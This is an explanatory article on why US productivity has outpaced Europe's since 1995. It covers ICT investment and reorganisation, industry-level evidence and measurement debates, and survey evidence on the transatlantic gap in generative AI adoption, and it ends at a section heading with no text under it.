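# Will Regional Gaps in AI Adoption Repeat the Productivity Divergence Between the United States and Europe?

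## What happened to American and European productivity after 1995?

Labour productivity is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services an economy produces per hour worked. In the long run it determines how fast wages and living standards grow, because a country can otherwise raise its income only by having more people work or having them work longer hours. For several decades after the Second World War, Western Europe's productivity gained on that of the United States. This stopped in the mid-1990s, and American productivity has grown faster than Europe's ever since.

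Much of the research on this divergence concerns information and communication technology (ICT), meaning computers, communications equipment and software. Economists distinguish ICT-producing industries, such as semiconductors and telecommunications, from ICT-using industries, such as retail, wholesale and finance, which buy a lot of the technology. Artificial intelligence has renewed interest in the divergence. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that American workers use generative AI on the job more than European workers do, and asked whether this "AI gap" will widen the productivity gap that computers helped to open.

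### Catch-up, slower catch-up, divergence

The usual long-run account is *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), by Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer. It compares the United States with the EU-15, the fifteen countries that were in the European Union before it expanded eastward in 2004, and divides the years after 1950 into three periods.

Between 1950 and 1973 output per hour grew by 5.3% a year in the EU-15 and by 2.5% in the United States. Europe started far behind, and its firms could grow quickly by rebuilding and by copying American machinery and methods of mass production. After 1973 growth slowed to 2.4% in the EU-15 and 1.2% in the United States. Europe was still catching up in output per hour, but no longer in income per head, because Europeans were working less. By 1995 output per hour in the EU-15 had reached 98% of the American level. The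 growth rates imply that it had been roughly two fifths of that level in 1950 and three quarters in 1973.

After 1995, American productivity growth rose by 1.1 percentage points to 2.3% a year, while growth in the EU-15 fell by 0.9 points to 1.5%. By 2004, European productivity was down to 90% of the American level. The end of catch-up accounts for some of the European slowdown, since a region at 98% of the American level has little left to copy. But it can only explain why European growth fell to the American rate, not why it fell below that rate when growth in the United States was speeding up and there was something new to copy.

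| Period | United States, % a year | Europe, % a year | European countries covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 2.5 | 5.3 | EU-15 |
| 1973–95 | 1.2 | 2.4 | EU-15 |
| 1995–2006 | 2.3 | 1.5 | EU-15 |
| 1995–2025 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 20 euro-area countries |

The last row comes from a different series. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a summary by Bick and his co-authors for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that output per hour rose by 88% in the United States between 1995 and 2025 and by 30% in the twenty countries that used the euro in 2025. For the same work, the discussion paper gives 85% and 29%, and the conference slides give 89% and 30%. All three versions come to about 2.1% a year in the United States and 0.9% in the euro area. In the slides, productivity grew faster in Europe than in the United States from 1980 to 1995, by 30% compared with 21%.

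### How wide the gap is now

The 88% figure probably overstates American growth slightly relative to Europe's, because it comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics series that covers only the nonfarm business sector, while the European figures cover the whole economy. Statisticians value much of government output at its cost of production, which leaves little room for measured productivity to grow. Data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) show output per hour in the whole American economy rising from $50.8 in 1995 to $84.1 in 2024, at 2020 prices, an increase of about 66%, or 1.8% a year. Productivity in the EU-27, the Union's current members, grew by 1.1% a year, helped by fast growth in poorer eastern members such as Poland, and fell from roughly 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024. Japan's productivity also grew by 1.1% a year and fell from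 73% to 62% of the American level, so Europe was not the only rich region that failed to keep up.

The gap widened unevenly. After the 2008 financial crisis, productivity grew slowly almost everywhere, including in the United States. Median growth across OECD countries halved, from 2.0% a year in 2001–07 to 1.0% in 2008–19. The United States then pulled ahead a second time, which van Ark (2026), in *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, traces to the mid-2010s and the spread of cloud computing and early AI. At 2024 prices, an hour of work produced 88 dollars of output in the United States and 79 in the euro area in 2018, compared with 102 and 81 in 2025. So 12 dollars of the present 21-dollar gap opened in those seven years, and generative AI went on general sale only late in that period.

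Productivity varies considerably across European countries. In 2025 output per hour was 94 dollars in Germany and the Netherlands, 89 in France, 78 in Britain, 74 in Italy and 73 in Spain. British productivity grew faster than the euro area's in the 1990s and early 2000s, but has grown slowly since the financial crisis.

Recent figures also show faster growth in the United States. American nonfarm business productivity grew by 2.1% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a data series republished in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. In the euro area, output per hour at the start of 2026 was only 2.0% above its level at the start of 2019, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026). The euro area figure is adjusted for Ireland, where the accounts of foreign multinationals distort the totals.

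### Did Europe fall behind at all?

Economists disagree about how to compare prices across countries, which affects how far these levels can be trusted. To compare output per hour in France and America, they convert euros into dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), the exchange rate at which the same basket of goods would cost the same in both places. The constant-price method does this for one benchmark year and fills in the other years from each country's own growth statistics. A country with slow official growth therefore appears relatively rich in the past. Ackerman, in *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US*, finds the implications absurd, such as that seventeen West European countries together produced 30% more than America in 1990. Converting each year's output at that year's PPP makes the two economies almost the same size in 2004, 2014 and 2024. Ackerman prefers the Penn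 World Table, a research dataset that draws on successive rounds of price surveys, and calculates from it that European output per hour has held at 92–94% of the American level since the early 2010s.

Ackerman illustrates part of the discrepancy with an example. America makes a million watches and half a million clocks, Europe makes half a million watches and a million clocks, and each item costs 1. The next year the price of watches falls to 0.9. Both regions make the same quantities as before, yet at current prices American output has dropped by 3.4% relative to Europe's. If the watches were computers and America also made more of them every year, much of the growth in volume would disappear from the current-price comparison because the price would be falling at the same time.

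*The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, argues against reading growth off a series of yearly PPPs, because the prices used for the comparison change each year. National accounts put growth in output per hour since 1995 at about 1.93% a year in the United States and 0.85% in France, and several independently built datasets also show much faster growth in the United States. Paul Krugman, who brought Ackerman's argument to a wide audience, accepts that European productivity has grown more slowly but objects to what is inferred from this about productivity levels. In *Europe Versus America*, he asks whether anyone really believes, on the basis of prices from two decades later, that Dutch workers in 2000 were much more productive than American ones.

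The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Growth in volumes is the right measure of how much more an economy can produce after adopting a new technology, and it shows a real divergence. The 98% figure for 1995 is less certain because it depends on the price benchmark. Even constant-price sources disagree about that year. Bergeaud (2024) puts the euro area slightly ahead, at 47.1 dollars an hour compared with 46.6 in the United States. The claim that Europe has grown more slowly since 1995 is therefore stronger than the claim that it had fully caught up by then.

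Some of the difference in growth could be a result of how output is measured, because American statisticians adjust more for quality improvements in digital goods, which raises measured output. Measurement could also understate the difference, because the American economy may hold more uncounted software, data and know-how. Van Ark concludes that measurement problems matter but cannot explain most of the divergence.

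### Growth accounting

To find out where growth comes from, economists split it into parts by a method called growth accounting. Suppose that output $Y$ depends on ICT capital, on other capital (buildings, vehicles, machines), on labour, and on a factor $A$ for how productively firms combine them. If markets are competitive, a firm goes on buying an input until the last unit adds as much to revenue as it costs. An input's share of total income then tells us how strongly output responds to it: if ICT capital earns 5% of all income, 1% more of it raises output by 0.05%. Dividing everything by hours worked gives

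$$\Delta \ln y = s_{ICT}\,\Delta \ln k_{ICT} + s_{O}\,\Delta \ln k_{O} + s_{L}\,\Delta \ln q + \Delta \ln A$$

where $y$ is output per hour, $k_{ICT}$ and $k_{O}$ are ICT capital and other capital per hour, and $q$ is the quality of labour, which rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. The weights $s_{ICT}$, $s_{O}$ and $s_{L}$ are the income shares, and they add up to one. The symbol $\Delta \ln$ stands for a growth rate, near enough.

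The last term is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which the OECD calls multifactor productivity. It is the part of output growth that growth in measured inputs does not account for. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder and can't be observed directly, it includes any errors in measuring the inputs as well as improvements in technology and organisation.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. ICT capital per hour grows by 15% a year and earns 5% of income, so it contributes 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points of productivity growth a year. Other capital per hour grows by 2% with a share of 28%, which adds 0.56 points, and labour quality grows by 0.3% with a share of 67%, which adds 0.20. If output per hour grows by 2.5%, the measured inputs account for 1.51 points and TFP growth is the remaining 0.99. ICT capital contributes this much despite its small share of income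 because its quantity grows so quickly, as the quantity of computing power did while its price collapsed.

These accounting results do not establish causes. Fast TFP growth attracts investment, so some of the growth attributed to capital would not have happened without the TFP growth.

### Making computers, buying them and reorganising around them

ICT can raise a country's productivity through three channels, and they land in different terms of the equation.

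A country can raise its productivity by making information and communications technology (ICT). When a chip factory gets twice the computing power out of the same labour and equipment, its total factor productivity (TFP) rises, and national TFP rises in proportion to the industry's size. ICT production has improved so fast that even a small sector can noticeably affect national productivity. Aghion and colleagues report an estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago that information technology makes up about 8% of American private-sector output and has produced about 45% of productivity growth since 1988.

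A country can also invest in the technology. An insurer that gives each clerk a computer raises its capital per hour, and the gain appears in the term $s_{ICT}\,\Delta \ln k_{ICT}$. The country does not need its own computer industry, because it can import the machines.

Firms can also reorganise around the technology. A retailer with barcode scanners knows what it sells each hour, but it gains little from this until it changes how it orders stock, runs its warehouses and deals with suppliers. Output then rises by more than the computers' share of income would predict, and the excess is counted as TFP growth. This growth appears in shops, warehouses and banks rather than in chip manufacturing.

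Reorganisation is also slow and expensive, and the national accounts record only part of it as investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity may dip while firms divert staff and money into redesigning work and training people, and it climbs later when the new arrangements begin to raise output. Flat figures in the early years of a technology are equally consistent with large later gains and with none.

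For the whole economy, the equation cannot be used to separate gains from reorganising work from gains in making technology, because both raise $A$. Separating them requires accounts for each industry, which suggest that much of the gap after 1995 opened in market services, such as trade, finance and business services.

### Similar prices, unequal returns

American firms invested more in computers and software than European firms, adopted them faster and earned larger productivity gains from them, even though Europeans could buy the same computers. Ackerman observes that actual prices of traded manufactured goods move almost together across countries. Official price indexes often diverge because statisticians adjust for quality differently. For example, recorded falls in mobile-phone prices between 2008 and 2018 ranged from 18% in Australia to more than 90% in Britain. Bick and colleagues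 correct for such differences when they compare American and European ICT capital.

European firms bought fewer computers than American firms did, at much the same price, which suggests that they expected a computer to do less for them. In the simplest model of investment, if computers cost the same and are equally useful everywhere, firms in similar industries should buy them until the return falls to the same level. Europe should then have followed America with a short lag, especially since European firms had adopted American technology with great success from 1950 to 1973.

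The usual explanation is complementarity. Two inputs are complements when having more of one raises the return to the other, as a scanner is worth more to a shop that can change its orders daily. If American firms had more of an input that complements computers, they would both buy more computers and gain more from each, which is the pattern in the figures. That input would have to be something that firms cannot simply order from abroad at the world price, as they can computers. One candidate is how firms manage their people, and another is how much freedom regulation and employment law give them to reorganise.

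## Which industries opened the gap, and how secure is that finding?

If European firms got less out of the same computers, the shortfall should appear in the industries that bought them, such as shops, wholesalers and banks. If Europe was instead weak at making computers, the shortfall should appear in a few parts of manufacturing and telecommunications. Researchers can distinguish the two using industry accounts from EU KLEMS, a free database that a research consortium built with European Commission funding, using the same definitions for the United States and Europe. It is named for the inputs it records, which are capital (K), labour, energy, materials and services. It separates ICT from other capital and sorts hours worked into eighteen groups by education, sex and age, so researchers can apply the growth accounting equation to each industry.

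### Where the gap opened

*Transatlantic Technologies* (Gordon and Sayed, 2020) uses EU KLEMS data to compare the United States with ten West European countries treated as one economy: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The table gives growth in output per hour for the market economy, which leaves out government, education, health and real estate. The last two columns show how much of the American lead came from faster growth in ICT capital per hour and how much from faster TFP growth. Other capital and the quality of labour account for the small remainder.

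| 1995–2005, % a year | United States | Ten European countries | Gap | Gap from ICT investment | Gap from TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market economy | 2.89 | 1.61 | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Goods production | 3.59 | 2.19 | 1.40 | −0.02 | 1.56 |
| Market services | 2.61 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The gap in growth rates was the same in goods as in services, but services are a much larger sector. The growth rates imply that services made up about 71% of the American market economy and 59% of the European one, and added roughly 1.9 points a year to American growth and 0.7 to European growth. *Productivity and Economic Growth in Europe* (Timmer, Inklaar and colleagues, 2011) reports nearly the same contributions for 1995–2007, 1.8 and 0.6 points. Services account for about nine tenths of the overall gap when each region's own sector shares are used, but about two thirds when the same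 shares are used for both, because part of the difference comes from the larger share of services in the American economy.

In goods production, ICT investment explains none of the gap. The largest difference was in electrical machinery, the industry that makes computer hardware, where output per hour grew by 17.6% a year in the United States and 4.8% in Europe. American productivity also grew faster in goods industries that used little ICT (2.9% against 1.5%). Europe did better in the goods industries that used ICT heavily, partly because productivity in American construction, which falls in this group, fell by about 1% a year.

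In market services, by contrast, America's lead came from industries that used ICT heavily, chiefly finance, trade and professional services. Their output per hour grew by 2.9% a year in America and 0.8% in Europe. The industry that makes software and runs telecommunications networks grew at almost the same pace on both sides, 4.0% a year in America and 3.8% in Europe, and service industries that used little ICT grew faster in Europe.

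Few economists had expected services to lead. In the 1960s William Baumol argued that many services cannot easily replace workers with machines, so growth must slow as rich economies shift towards them. After 1995, however, growth accelerated in most American service industries. Europe's mix of industries explains little of its slower growth. Gordon and Sayed recalculated productivity growth in ten European countries for 1995–2005, using the American mix but keeping each industry's own growth rate. The result was 1.28% a year instead of 1.26%.

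### Shops and warehouses

Redoulès (2025), in *Understanding the EU-US labour productivity gap*, puts productivity growth in retail and wholesale trade at 4.7% a year in the United States and 2.1% in the EU-27 between 1995 and 2007. Three sectors contributed about equally to Europe's relative decline in those years: trade, manufacturing, and finance and real estate.

A modern stock-management system is expensive to set up but cheap to extend. A chain with five hundred shops pays once for the software that links its tills to its warehouses, while an independent shop would have to recover most of that cost from its own sales. As chains replace independents, output per hour in the industry rises even if no surviving shop becomes more efficient. *Market services productivity across Europe and the US* (Inklaar, Timmer and van Ark, 2008) cites research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan which found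 that much of the productivity growth in American retailing came from the spread of national chains.

Industry accounts record such a shift as TFP growth. Computers contributed to this gain by increasing large chains' advantage over their rivals, but a chain also needs sites, planning permission and staff who will work to the new system.

### Did computers cause it?

Inklaar and colleagues examined market services in more detail, country by country, for ten European countries, with Finland in place of Sweden. The table gives growth in output per hour and, for the later period, how many percentage points of that growth came from ICT capital and from TFP.

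| Market services, % a year | 1980–95 | 1995–2004 | From ICT capital, 1995–2004 | From TFP, 1995–2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Britain | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Netherlands | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Finland | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| France | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Belgium | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Denmark | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Germany | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
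| Austria | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Spain | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.2 |
| Italy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

ICT capital raised productivity in every country. On average it contributed four times as much as all other capital, although firms spent two or three times as much on buildings, vehicles and other machinery. This is because computers become obsolete within a few years while their replacements get cheaper, so holding one for a year costs 50–60% of its purchase price, compared with under 10% for a building. A firm will buy a computer only if it earns enough each year to cover that cost, so growth accounting gives ICT capital a correspondingly large weight.

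ICT investment explains much less of the difference between countries. The United States outgrew the simple average of the ten European countries by 2.1 points a year, of which about 0.6 came from ICT capital and 1.3 from TFP. Danish service firms invested 6.2% of their value added in ICT, slightly more than American firms, and ICT capital contributed as much to growth in Denmark as in the United States. Yet Danish TFP fell, and productivity grew by less than 1% a year. Finnish and Dutch firms got far less growth from ICT capital but matched or beat American TFP growth. The later data that Gordon and Sayed use attribute a larger share of the gap in services, about half, to ICT investment, so the exact split is uncertain.

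Computers could still have caused the TFP differences if they brought benefits beyond what firms paid for them, for instance by making a better way of working possible. In that case TFP should have grown faster where firms used more ICT. Inklaar and colleagues tested this on nine service industries in eleven countries from 1980 to 2004, 2,376 observations in all, with the equation

$$\Delta \ln A = \beta\,G + \gamma\,X + \delta\,(X \times G)$$

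where $A$ is TFP, $G$ is how far the industry lies behind the world leader, and $X$ is its use of ICT. Additional terms allow for anything that makes a country, an industry or a year unusual throughout. The estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.02, so laggards catch up slowly. A typical industry, at 69% of the leader's level, would grow about 0.7 points a year faster than the leader for this reason.

The effect of ICT, $\gamma$, was indistinguishable from zero when ICT use was measured by its share in costs, and slightly negative when it was measured by the growth of ICT capital. Allowing more time for the benefits to appear did not change the result. On this evidence, firms earned ordinary returns on computers, much as they did on other machinery.

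This rules out the simplest version of the claim, that a country gets faster TFP growth by installing more computers. It leaves open whether computers had unusually high returns in the United States alone. The regression estimates a single $\gamma$ for eleven countries, ten of them European, so an effect confined to one country would largely disappear in the average. Inklaar and colleagues mention two earlier studies that found unusually high returns to ICT in the United States but not in Britain.

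Gordon and Sayed tested, separately for each region, whether ICT-intensive industries sped up more than the rest after 1995. They counted an industry as ICT-intensive if ICT made up an above-median share of its investment in 1991–95. Because this classification predates the acceleration, fast growth after 1995 cannot have put an industry in the ICT-intensive group. In the United States, labour productivity growth accelerated by 1.6 points a year more in these industries than in others, and by 2.4 points more in services. TFP growth accelerated by 1.3 points more. In Europe, the figures for the whole economy were 0.1 for labour productivity and 0.5 for TFP, neither distinguishable from zero.

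TFP gains followed ICT use in the United States but not in Europe. European industries devoted almost as large a share of their investment to ICT as American industries did, but ICT capital contributed about half as much to their growth.

The evidence for the American result is limited. It covers only 27 industries, the TFP estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the ICT-intensive industries may have had something else in common, such as fiercer competition. The effect also does not appear in American goods production, except in computer manufacturing. American ICT investment slumped after 2000, but productivity kept growing quickly until 2005. Firms may have needed years to reorganise around machines they already had, or the machines may not have been the main cause of the growth.

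The accounts support the claim that computers contributed to the gap, but not that they caused it on their own. Faster investment in ICT directly explains between a third and a half of America's lead in market services. Most or all of the rest came from efficiency gains, which were larger in ICT-intensive industries in America but not in Europe. This pattern fits the idea that computers need a complement, but it does not show what that complement is. When Inklaar and colleagues' paper was presented, Philippe Aghion found it puzzling that none of the standard explanations worked. Anne Sibert suggested studying ICT together with regulation, because computers matter more where firms can easily reorganise. The paper itself points to management and working practices, which spread less readily between firms than machinery does.

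### After 2005: making technology or using it?

The American acceleration lasted about ten years. Between 2005 and 2015, output per hour in the market economy grew by 0.86% a year in the United States and 0.72% in the ten European countries Gordon and Sayed studied. In service industries that used ICT heavily, it grew by 0.52% a year in both regions. The United States still had clearly faster growth in the industries that made ICT, at 4.0% a year against 2.4%.

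Gordon and Sayed conclude that ICT gave American productivity a one-time lift. Firms took about a decade to adopt the new methods. Growth then fell back, but productivity stayed higher than it would otherwise have been. On this view, Europe missed that lift, but the technology itself did not make it inevitable that the gap would keep widening.

The gap widened again, and the industries responsible changed. According to Redoulès, productivity grew by 1.2% a year in the United States and 1.0% in the EU-27 between 2007 and 2019. The largest difference was in information and communication, which includes software and telecommunications (5.8% against 2.2%), while manufacturing productivity grew faster in Europe. From 2019 to 2024, overall productivity grew by 1.9% a year in the United States and 0.6% in the EU-27. The difference in information and communication grew to 7% against 1.3%, but business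 services contributed more to the gap, with productivity growing by 4.3% a year in the United States and 1.2% in Europe.

Van Ark divides the recent gap among 57 industries in the United States and most of the euro area. Between 2018 and 2025, output per hour in the market economy grew by about 2.4% a year in America and 0.3% in Europe. Differences in the mix of industries account for only a fifth of the gap, although that share is larger than in 1995–2005. Makers of digital goods and services account for over a third, though they produce 12% of value added in America and 8% in Europe. Programming, computer consultancy and information services alone account for about a fifth of the gap, because their productivity grew by 10.3% a year in America and 1.5% in Europe. Trade, professional services and administrative services, which mainly use technology, account for close to 40%.

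The European Central Bank attributes about two thirds of the gap to high-tech sectors, according to *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* (Meyers, 2025), which cites the bank's president, Christine Lagarde. This is nearly double the share that van Ark finds for digital producers. A definition of "high-tech" that included the heaviest users of technology could bring the figures closer, but it would also blur the distinction between making technology and using it. Meyers adds that since 2014 productivity has also grown significantly faster among non-tech firms in America. According to Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026), Lagarde said in Geneva that the commercial gains from ICT were "captured disproportionately elsewhere". That fairly describes who sold the technology, but the larger part of Europe's shortfall in 1995–2005 was in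 the shops, banks and offices that bought it.

From 2005 until well into the 2010s, America's remaining lead seems to have come mostly from industries that make technology, and since about 2018 from both those that make it and those that use it. It is less clear how much technology contributed to growth in the industries that use it. Van Ark notes that the data cannot isolate the contribution of digitalisation within market services, so faster growth in American consulting or administrative firms may not be a gain from software.

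### What measurement could change

Three of the usual objections concern the price of computers, purchasing power parities and hours worked. They affect different parts of the finding.

American price indices for computers fall when a faster machine sells for the same money. If European indices fall too slowly, they understate European ICT investment. Suppose that ICT capital earns 5% of a retailer's income and grows by 15% a year, but is measured as growing by only 10%. Its recorded contribution to growth is then 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.75, and the other 0.25 points are counted as TFP. The retailer's measured output per hour is the same either way. For a computer manufacturer, the same five-point error would reduce measured output growth by nearly as much.

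Mismeasured computer prices therefore cannot explain why American retailers pulled ahead, although they could affect how much of the lead we credit to investment. They matter much more for the electrical machinery industry's 17.6% a year. On investment, Inklaar and colleagues reply that by the mid-2000s France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain had their own quality-adjusted price indices, which typically fell by about 10% a year. For the five countries in their sample without one, they used a harmonised index that draws on American prices.

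Purchasing power parities affect comparisons of productivity levels, not industry growth rates. Levels matter for the regression above because it measures how far each industry lies behind the leader, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking. A crude calculation for 1997, with one price conversion for the whole economy and a count of workers, puts German TFP in market services at 75% of the American level. Counting hours instead of workers raises it to 83%, and also adjusting for the more educated American workforce raises it to 101%. With separate price conversions for each industry and finer measures of capital and purchased inputs, it reaches 109%.

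By this last method, five of the ten European countries were ahead of the United States. Wendy Carlin, who discussed the paper, pointed out that if this were right, Europe would already lead in most market services and its problem would have to be redefined. She doubted some of the results, including Italy's first place in finance, and suggested that high profits from weak competition might be inflating measured TFP. Education data may also miss Germany's vocational training. In a more detailed comparison of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Germany had the highest skills in every service industry, and counting those skills would lower its TFP.

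The choice between constant and current prices also affects more recent comparisons. Redoulès finds that the EU-27 has lost ground to the United States since 2019 at constant prices, but not at each year's own prices and purchasing power parities. If this is because American digital products became cheaper, then buyers, including Europeans, received some of the gain, and the American lead in producing technology harms European living standards less than the constant-price figures imply.

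Hours worked are difficult to compare because countries collect the data in different ways. Switching between hours and workers as the measure of labor moves Dutch TFP in 1997 from 77% to 88% of the American level, and Italian TFP from 84% to 75%. But a constant error in counting hours would not affect growth rates. Europe's errors would have had to change in the same direction year after year to produce the divergence after 1995.

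The measurement of services output is a more serious worry for growth rates. Around 2000, European statistical offices graded their own methods for separating changes in volume from changes in price as A (most appropriate), B (acceptable) or C (unacceptable). On average, C methods covered 26% of the value added in market services, but one small country used them for 77% and another for only 5%. In retail and wholesale trade the share was 22%. When two of the same researchers recalculated retail output with a better method, growth rates changed somewhat but the broad differences between countries remained, so the evidence from trade is fairly secure. In finance and in business services the share was 46%, and business services contributed most to the widening of the gap after 2019.

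## How far apart are the regions in their use of AI?

In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% of workers in six European countries. These figures are the most comparable evidence on the gap, because Bick and colleagues asked the same question in every country in the same weeks. Surveys of firms are much harder to compare, and one of them shows no gap.

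### Workers

Bick and colleagues surveyed the United States, the four largest European economies (Germany, Britain, France and Italy), and Sweden and the Netherlands, which are among the leaders in the European Commission's index of digital progress. They questioned about 5,000 adults per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026, all of whom had worked in the previous week. They defined generative AI, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording copies a question about computers that the American government asked households every few years between 1984 and 2003.

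The respondents belong to a commercial panel that recruits its members online, so they probably use AI more than other people do. Weighting the answers to match each country's workforce by age, education and similar traits cannot fully correct for this. But the bias should be similar in all seven countries, and if it is, it raises the levels more than it distorts the gap between regions. The levels also have some support from the United States, where an earlier round of the survey gave much the same figure for ChatGPT use as a survey that drew its respondents from random addresses and included people without internet access. Sadun's *Discussion of Mind the Gap* compares the 43% with a separate American estimate of 46% by Hartley and colleagues.

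Among the six European countries, the worker adoption rate ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. In 2025 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked households whether they had used generative AI in the past three months and for what purpose. Its results rank the countries in nearly the same order, but the rates differ by about three percentage points for France, Sweden and the Netherlands, 10 for Germany and 12.5 for Italy. Eurostat's lower figure for Italy is probably too low, because about a year earlier an Italian survey had already found that a fifth of adults had used AI in the past month, the same share Eurostat reports for the past three months. If Eurostat's figure were right, Italy would be even further behind America.

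The gap is wider in time spent using AI. Bick and colleagues asked AI users how many days they had used it in the past week and roughly how long they had used it each day. They estimate that American workers spent 5.2% of their working hours using generative AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple the share in Germany, France and Italy. That is about two hours of a 40-hour week, averaged over all workers, including the majority who never use AI. Users alone average nearly five hours a week in the United States and a little under three in Britain.

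These estimates are rough. Respondents reported their use in bands, such as one to four hours a day, and the researchers counted anyone above four hours as using AI for exactly four. That understates use by the heaviest users, and if they are more common in the United States, it understates the American lead too. Respondents may also overlook AI built into other products, such as the summaries above search results. Hours are a poor measure of the use of AI agents, which can work for a long time on one short instruction.

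Europeans lag Americans less in private use of AI than in use at work. Depending on the European country, the American adoption rate was 11–41% higher outside work and 18–68% higher at work. Something about European jobs or employers seems to hold back use among people who already know the tools. About half of the gap at work is associated with differences in occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers' characteristics, and management is one possible explanation for the rest.

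### Firms

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI range from 7% to 78%, and estimates for Germany range from 26% to 65%. The figures come from four surveys with different questions and respondents.

| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, early 2025 | Person in charge of IT; firms with 10 or more employees | Any of eight listed technologies, for any purpose | not covered | EU-27 20%, Germany 26% |
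| Eurostat, early 2025 | The same | AI in production or service processes | not covered | EU-27 4% |
| US Census Bureau, early 2025 | Not specified; firms of every size | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 7% | not covered |
| US Census Bureau, November 2025 | The same | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 17% | not covered |
| Executive survey, published 2026 | Senior executives; many large firms | Any AI technology, weighted by employment | 78% | Britain 71%, Germany 65% |
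| Investment survey, mid-2025 | Firms outside finance with 5 or more employees | Generative AI | 36% | EU-27 37% |

The American figure of 7% and the European figure of 20% measure different things. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used to produce goods or services, whereas Eurostat counts firms that use AI for any purpose and then asks which functions it assists, including marketing, accounting, logistics and production. A furniture maker that used AI to write its advertisements and check its invoices, but not to make furniture, would therefore count as a user in Eurostat's survey but not in the Census Bureau's. About 4% of European firms use AI for production, which is the figure to compare with the American 7%. On that measure, only two European countries, Sweden and Austria, had a higher rate than the United States.

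Bick and colleagues estimated the share of American firms that use AI for any purpose from the relationship between Eurostat's two measures. European countries where a larger share of firms use AI in production also tend to have a larger share that use it for any purpose (the correlation is 0.86). Based on this relationship, the American production rate of 7% gives a projected rate of 34% for any purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands and well above the EU's 20%. The cruder method of multiplying by five gives 35%. However, few European countries have a production rate as high as 7%, so only a handful of observations determine that end of the fitted line.

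When the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, 17% of firms reported using AI, half the projected rate. Firm size does not explain the shortfall, because a similar gap remains among firms with at least ten employees. The wording of the questions may explain more of it. Eurostat asks about eight technologies, including speech recognition, text analysis and image generation, so a manager who would not have thought of the company's transcription software as AI may recognise it in the list. The Census Bureau asks one general question about the past two weeks. When it ran a supplement with a detailed list in the winter of 2023–24, more firms reported using AI than in the standard survey. The Census Bureau also does not specify who should answer, while Eurostat asks for the person responsible for IT.

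These differences suggest that the Census figures understate American use by European standards, and that the true American lead in production use is larger than 7% against 4%. But the examples each survey gives of AI in production could have the opposite effect. Eurostat lists predictive maintenance, spotting defects by camera, drones and robots, while the Census Bureau's examples included natural language processing and virtual agents. A consulting firm that drafts its reports with a chatbot may well have said yes to the American question and no to the European one. An American lead among firms is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain, and no survey has yet confirmed the projected 34%.

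The newer American figures are higher. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17–20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20–23% expected to be using it within six months. Such forecasts have been fairly accurate, since about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months and the actual rate in June matched, according to a note comparing American surveys (Federal Reserve, 2026). By December 2026 the share of firms using AI had reached about a quarter, according to Census figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

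Most firms are tiny, so AI can reach much of the workforce even when only a small share of firms use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. At about the same time, 43% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. If the 32% and 43% figures were both exact, at least one worker in ten would be using AI in a workplace where the employer reports none. Some of these people work in government, which the Census survey of businesses leaves out, and others presumably use AI without telling anyone. Undercounting by firms probably explains the rest of the difference.

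Executives report far more AI use than government surveys do. Yotzov and colleagues, whose results Bick and Sadun both discuss, asked senior executives in four countries and found adoption rates of 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Part of the excess comes from weighting firms by employment, without which the American figure is 69%. Large firms are also overrepresented: about 30% of the American firms sampled have at least 100 employees, compared with 2% of all American firms. Executives also answer questions about their own use of AI before questions about their firm's, which may lead some to confuse the two. The German figure is two and a half times Eurostat's, although the two surveys list similar technologies and Eurostat also questions well-informed people. These rates are hard to believe as averages for all firms, but the order of the countries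 is still informative, and the United States comes first.

The broadest survey question gives a high figure even among smaller companies. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized European firms in a Eurobarometer survey commissioned by the European Commission used AI or "algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems for scheduling staff or tracking performance, some of which involve no AI. Most of the users described their use as limited and experimental.

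### Evidence that the gap is small

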